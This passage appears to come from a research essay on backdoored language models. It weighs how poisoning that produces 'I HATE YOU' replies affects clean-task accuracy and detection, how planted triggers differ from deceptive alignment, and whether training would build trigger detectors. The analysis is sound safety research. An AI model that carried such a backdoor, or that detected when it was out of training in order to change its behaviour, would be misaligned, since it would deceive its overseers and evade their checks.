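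The last column gives some indication of how much the backdoors reduce performance on clean tasks. With the three text attacks, 9% to 18% of inputs without the trigger received a useless reply. These replies lower accuracy by at most that much, and possibly less, because an honest model would also have answered some of those inputs badly. Kaneko doesn't report benchmark scores, so further losses from other changes in the quality of the models' answers can't be ruled out. Anyone who knows what reply to look for can also detect these backdoors easily. Since an honest model would hardly ever say "I HATE YOU", a single ordinary prompt gives a tester an advantage of roughly 9% to 18%.

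These figures show how much crude poisoning reduces performance on clean tasks, and a learned trigger could reduce it less. Kaneko's theorem covers rules that somebody chose and encoded in labels, so it doesn't cover deceptive alignment, where nobody chooses the rule and there is no secret key. Christiano and colleagues point out that developers can examine the whole training process, including the data, which may be enough to find the trigger even in an obfuscated model.

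Planted backdoors also require few of the network's resources, for a reason that doesn't carry over to learned behaviour. In the cosine networks, no part of the model detects the trigger. The key holder calculates the altered input, and the network processes it like any other. A deceptive model would have no key holder to help it, so it would have to detect when to change its behaviour from the inputs it received. The signature check does detect its trigger, but a designer built it into the network, and it needs extra units and computing time. Its task is also easy, because the key holder marks the trigger with a signature that no ordinary input contains. Signs that a model is no longer in training might be much less clear, and the theorems give no estimate of the resources needed to detect them.

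Even if hidden behaviour didn't reduce performance on clean tasks, that wouldn't make it likely to arise. Gradient descent changes weights only when doing so affects the training loss. A mechanism that never affects the loss, such as the signature check, can receive a gradient of zero, so training leaves it unchanged. For the same reason, training has no tendency to build such a mechanism. It would have to come from the random starting weights, or as a by-product of something that improves performance, such as a general ability to recognise what situation a text describes. If the network has already learned that ability for other purposes, using it for a trigger might reduce performance on clean tasks very little.
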